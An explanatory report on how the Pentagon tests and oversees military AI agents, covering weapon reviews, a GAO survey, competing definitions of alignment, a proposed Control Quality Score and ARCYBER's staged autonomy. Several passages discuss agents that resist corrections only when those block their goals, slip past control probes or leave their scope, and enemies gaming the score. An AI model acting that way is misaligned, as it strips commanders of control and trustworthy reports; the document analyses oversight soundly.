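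A weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment or targets change substantially from what officials approved. It is hard to say what counts as substantial for a learned system. A new version of a commercial model may have different tendencies even with the same name, prompt and tools, as Anthropic's replays of its own incidents showed. Under its January strategy, the Pentagon aims to make new commercial models available to the force within 30 days of their release. Even completing 3,000 runs without a violation, enough to put the violation rate below about 0.1 percent, would take 100 runs a day for all 30 days and leave no time to act on the results.

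The directive also makes one official responsible for "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of a weapon. Those for the AI elements are supposed to come from the department's ethical principles. One principle is that relevant personnel should understand how developers built the system and be able to audit its data sources, which the buyer of a commercial model usually can't do.

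### How closely projects follow the guidelines

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, examined ten AI projects in October 2026, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarizes the results. Six of the ten officials surveyed said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, which date from a 2021 memo. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment.

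The last answer is the most worrying for misalignment, which may appear only after deployment. But the survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, too few to establish a rate for the department, and some were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which are nonbinding guidance. The office that helps teams apply them, though, had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

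The Pentagon is also reassigning responsibility for testing. On 30 September, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a small office for unmanned systems will handle developmental testing, while a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. Combining the task force's three jobs should get lessons from tests to the troops quickly, but it also means that a system's intended users will judge whether it is ready.

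The 2026 defense authorization act requires cross-functional teams to assess AI models. It also requires security frameworks for AI and sandboxes for experimenting with it. A common assessment would let the Pentagon compare projects that now choose their own measures, but it would help with misalignment only if the teams measured what a model tends to do, not just how well it performs.

### Aligned with whom

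The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office defines alignment in terms of human preferences or values. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) defines it as consistency with the "intended goals, ethical constraints, and rules of engagement" that human commanders set. A system can meet only one of these definitions, even though they sound similar.

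Suppose a commander lawfully orders an agent to shut down an enemy air-defense network just before a raid. This will also cut the heating overnight in a housing block on the same power line, which the commander has judged acceptable under the rules of engagement. If the agent shuts the network down on time, it passes Browne and Bailey's test. It may well fail a test based on the preferences of people in general, since many would object to leaving families without heat. If another agent warns the residents an hour beforehand, most people might approve, but the enemy also sees the warning and the raid fails.

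The conflict disappears if "human preferences" means the commander's preferences. If the definition doesn't specify whose preferences count, a developer and a military buyer can disagree about whether a model is aligned even when they have identical test results.

Browne and Bailey's definition is too broad. They count a language model's false statements and bias as alignment failures. An intelligence tool that mistakenly reported an enemy battalion in a blurry photograph would therefore count as misaligned, even though the problem is its reliability rather than its goal.

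The Pentagon has long rated new technology on a readiness scale from 1 to 9. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI system could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail when its inputs differ from its training data. They would add five separate gates: alignment, justified confidence (evidence that the system performs reliably), governance, data and human readiness. A system would have to meet the minimum for each, so excellent accuracy couldn't make up for failing on alignment.

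The framework suggests that a system might pass the alignment gate if extensive testing shows no violation of certain constraints. This rule is sensible, but a clean test record can't rule out later violations, and the framework acknowledges that complete assurance is arguably impossible. It is also meant for narrow systems that do specific tasks under human supervision, a description that fits ECHOTRIBBLE's planned agents poorly.

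### Agreement with a chosen expert

One way to settle whose preferences count is to choose a specific person and measure how closely the AI's decisions match theirs. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a program called In the Moment in 2022 to study this approach for battlefield triage, where a medic decides which casualties to treat first. Researchers give an algorithm and a trusted human decision-maker the same kinds of cases and score how closely their decisions match. Triage suits this research because competent medics often disagree, so there are no agreed right answers to score the algorithm against.

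Disagreement makes the score hard to interpret. In a hypothetical example, two medics each decide the same 100 cases, with two options per case, and agree on 80 of them. An algorithm that copies the first medic exactly scores 100 percent against her and 80 percent against her colleague. If the testers average the two scores, no algorithm can get more than 90 percent, because every choice in the 20 disputed cases matches only one medic. An algorithm that tossed a coin in those 20 cases would also average 90 percent, despite having no consistent values.

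Scoring against one medic removes that ceiling, but the score is still ambiguous. Suppose two algorithms each score 90 percent against the first medic. One differs from her in ten disputed cases, where it makes the same choice as her colleague. The other differs from her in ten cases on which both medics agree. A competent medic would defend all ten of the first algorithm's differing choices and none of the second's. A useful report would therefore score the disputed and undisputed cases separately.

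Even if an algorithm's choices match a medic's perfectly, the match doesn't prove that it shares her goal. The algorithm might prioritize the most badly wounded, or it might prioritize whoever is nearest the door, if the medics in the training cases always put the worst cases there. Similarly, reaching the coin in CoinRun didn't prove that the agent was pursuing the coin.

### A score for control

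Sahoo, who proposed the Interpretive Alignment Score, wants to combine it with five other measures in a Control Quality Score (CQS) that commanders could watch during a mission:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Each part of the score ranges from 0 to 1, and the overall score is the lowest of them, so good communication can't offset a refusal to accept corrections. Above 0.8 the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8 the commander checks more often, and between 0.4 and 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4 they need explicit authorization for each action, and below 0.2 they stop acting on their own. Software outside the agents enforces these restrictions, so the agents can't avoid them by arguing.

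The proposal has not been tested on real agents, and Sahoo lists calibrating the six measures as future work. The only demonstration is the hypothetical mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing and an enemy feeds them false sensor data.

| Part of the score | Start | Minute 23 | Minute 28 | Minute 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n₁: agents read orders as the operator meant them | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
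| n₂: behavior changes as much as a correction requires | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| n₃: agents and operator hold similar beliefs | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| n₄: share of the budget for irreversible actions still unspent | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| n₅: last confirmed status report is recent | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| n₆: share of drones that respond and behave consistently | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
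| Control Quality Score | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Sahoo's calculation seems to use inconsistent targets. At minute 28, one drone makes only 40 percent of the change that the commander ordered. Sahoo divides 0.4 by a target of 0.6 to get 0.67, which is above the alert level for that measure, so the drone sets off no alert even though it mostly ignored the order. The target seems to be 1 at the other times. A target of 1 at minute 28 would have given 0.4, and the overall score would have fallen to the bottom of the band that permits only reversible actions.

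The scenario also overstates the recovery. By minute 45, the score is back to 0.86 and normal operations resume. But n₄ counts irreversible actions cumulatively, so it can't rise above 0.71 unless the commander grants a new budget, which isn't in the scenario. Both problems are easy to fix, but they suggest that the thresholds should be tried on recorded missions before anyone uses them.

More fundamentally, the score measures control, which is only part of alignment. An agent with the wrong goal would score well as long as its goal and its orders called for the same actions. The score can also fall when an agent is right. If an agent is 90 percent confident that a server is infected and the operator mistakenly puts the probability at 20 percent, the gap lowers the score. An enemy might exploit this by planting data that drives the score down until the agents restrict themselves. Sahoo calls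 this "denial-of-governance" and suggests varying the thresholds unpredictably.

The most practical idea in the paper is the control probe, a small, harmless correction that looks like any other command. Commanders could issue probes throughout a mission to check whether the agent still obeys. Probes should catch an agent that has lost track of its orders. They are less likely to catch one that resists only when a correction would stop it from achieving its goal, because it can obey a harmless correction with almost no effect on that goal.

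### "None have strayed"

ARCYBER has not published a score of this kind. It gives its agents more freedom in steps, first moving them from the sandbox to the Army's network and then from one task to the next. In October 2026, Lawrence quoted Eubank as saying, "As they get trained and learn, we open the framework up." According to MeriTalk, the staff ask for each task whether to let the agent do it alone or have a person check it. Eubank told the same conference that none of the agents "have strayed to this point," and credited the command's "tight framework."

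The steps themselves are a good idea, because a mistake in a sandbox harms nobody and restricting an agent to a few kinds of action limits the kinds of damage it can do. The Army isn't rushing the last step. Eubank called it an open question whether "we as humans" are "ready to let the agent actually take action," according to The Vanguard USA.

The claim about straying is harder to assess because it depends on numbers that the command hasn't published. Suppose the agents have completed 1,000 missions on the network without a known violation. If the missions were independent and the reviewers caught everything, the violation rate would probably be below 0.3 percent. But the command retrains its agents. If it has done so ten times, at equal intervals, the current version has completed only 100 missions, and the bound rises to about 3 percent. If the reviewers also notice only 60 percent of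 violations, the bound rises to about 5 percent, or 50 violations per 1,000 missions instead of three.

To support the claim, the command would first have to define straying and say whether failed attempts count. It would then need to know how many missions each version of each agent ran in the sandbox and on the network, and in how many of them the agent had both an opportunity and a reason to leave its scope. The command would learn very little from a thousand easy missions with no forbidden shortcut. It could estimate what share of violations its reviewers miss by planting known violations in the logs and counting how many they find.

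Using the record to justify giving agents more freedom poses a further difficulty. When a human is in the loop for all of the work, the record reflects the agents and people together. If a person rejects an agent's bad proposal, the action is never taken and the record doesn't count it. Without that person, the agent could carry out such proposals. Before relaxing oversight, the command could measure this tendency by having each agent commit to a proposed action before a person sees it, then logging how often the person rejects it.

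The pressure to loosen agents' limits will probably grow. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" in place of systems in which a person initiates them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide them. Without them, a command that loosens its agents' limits has to decide for itself what counts as straying.
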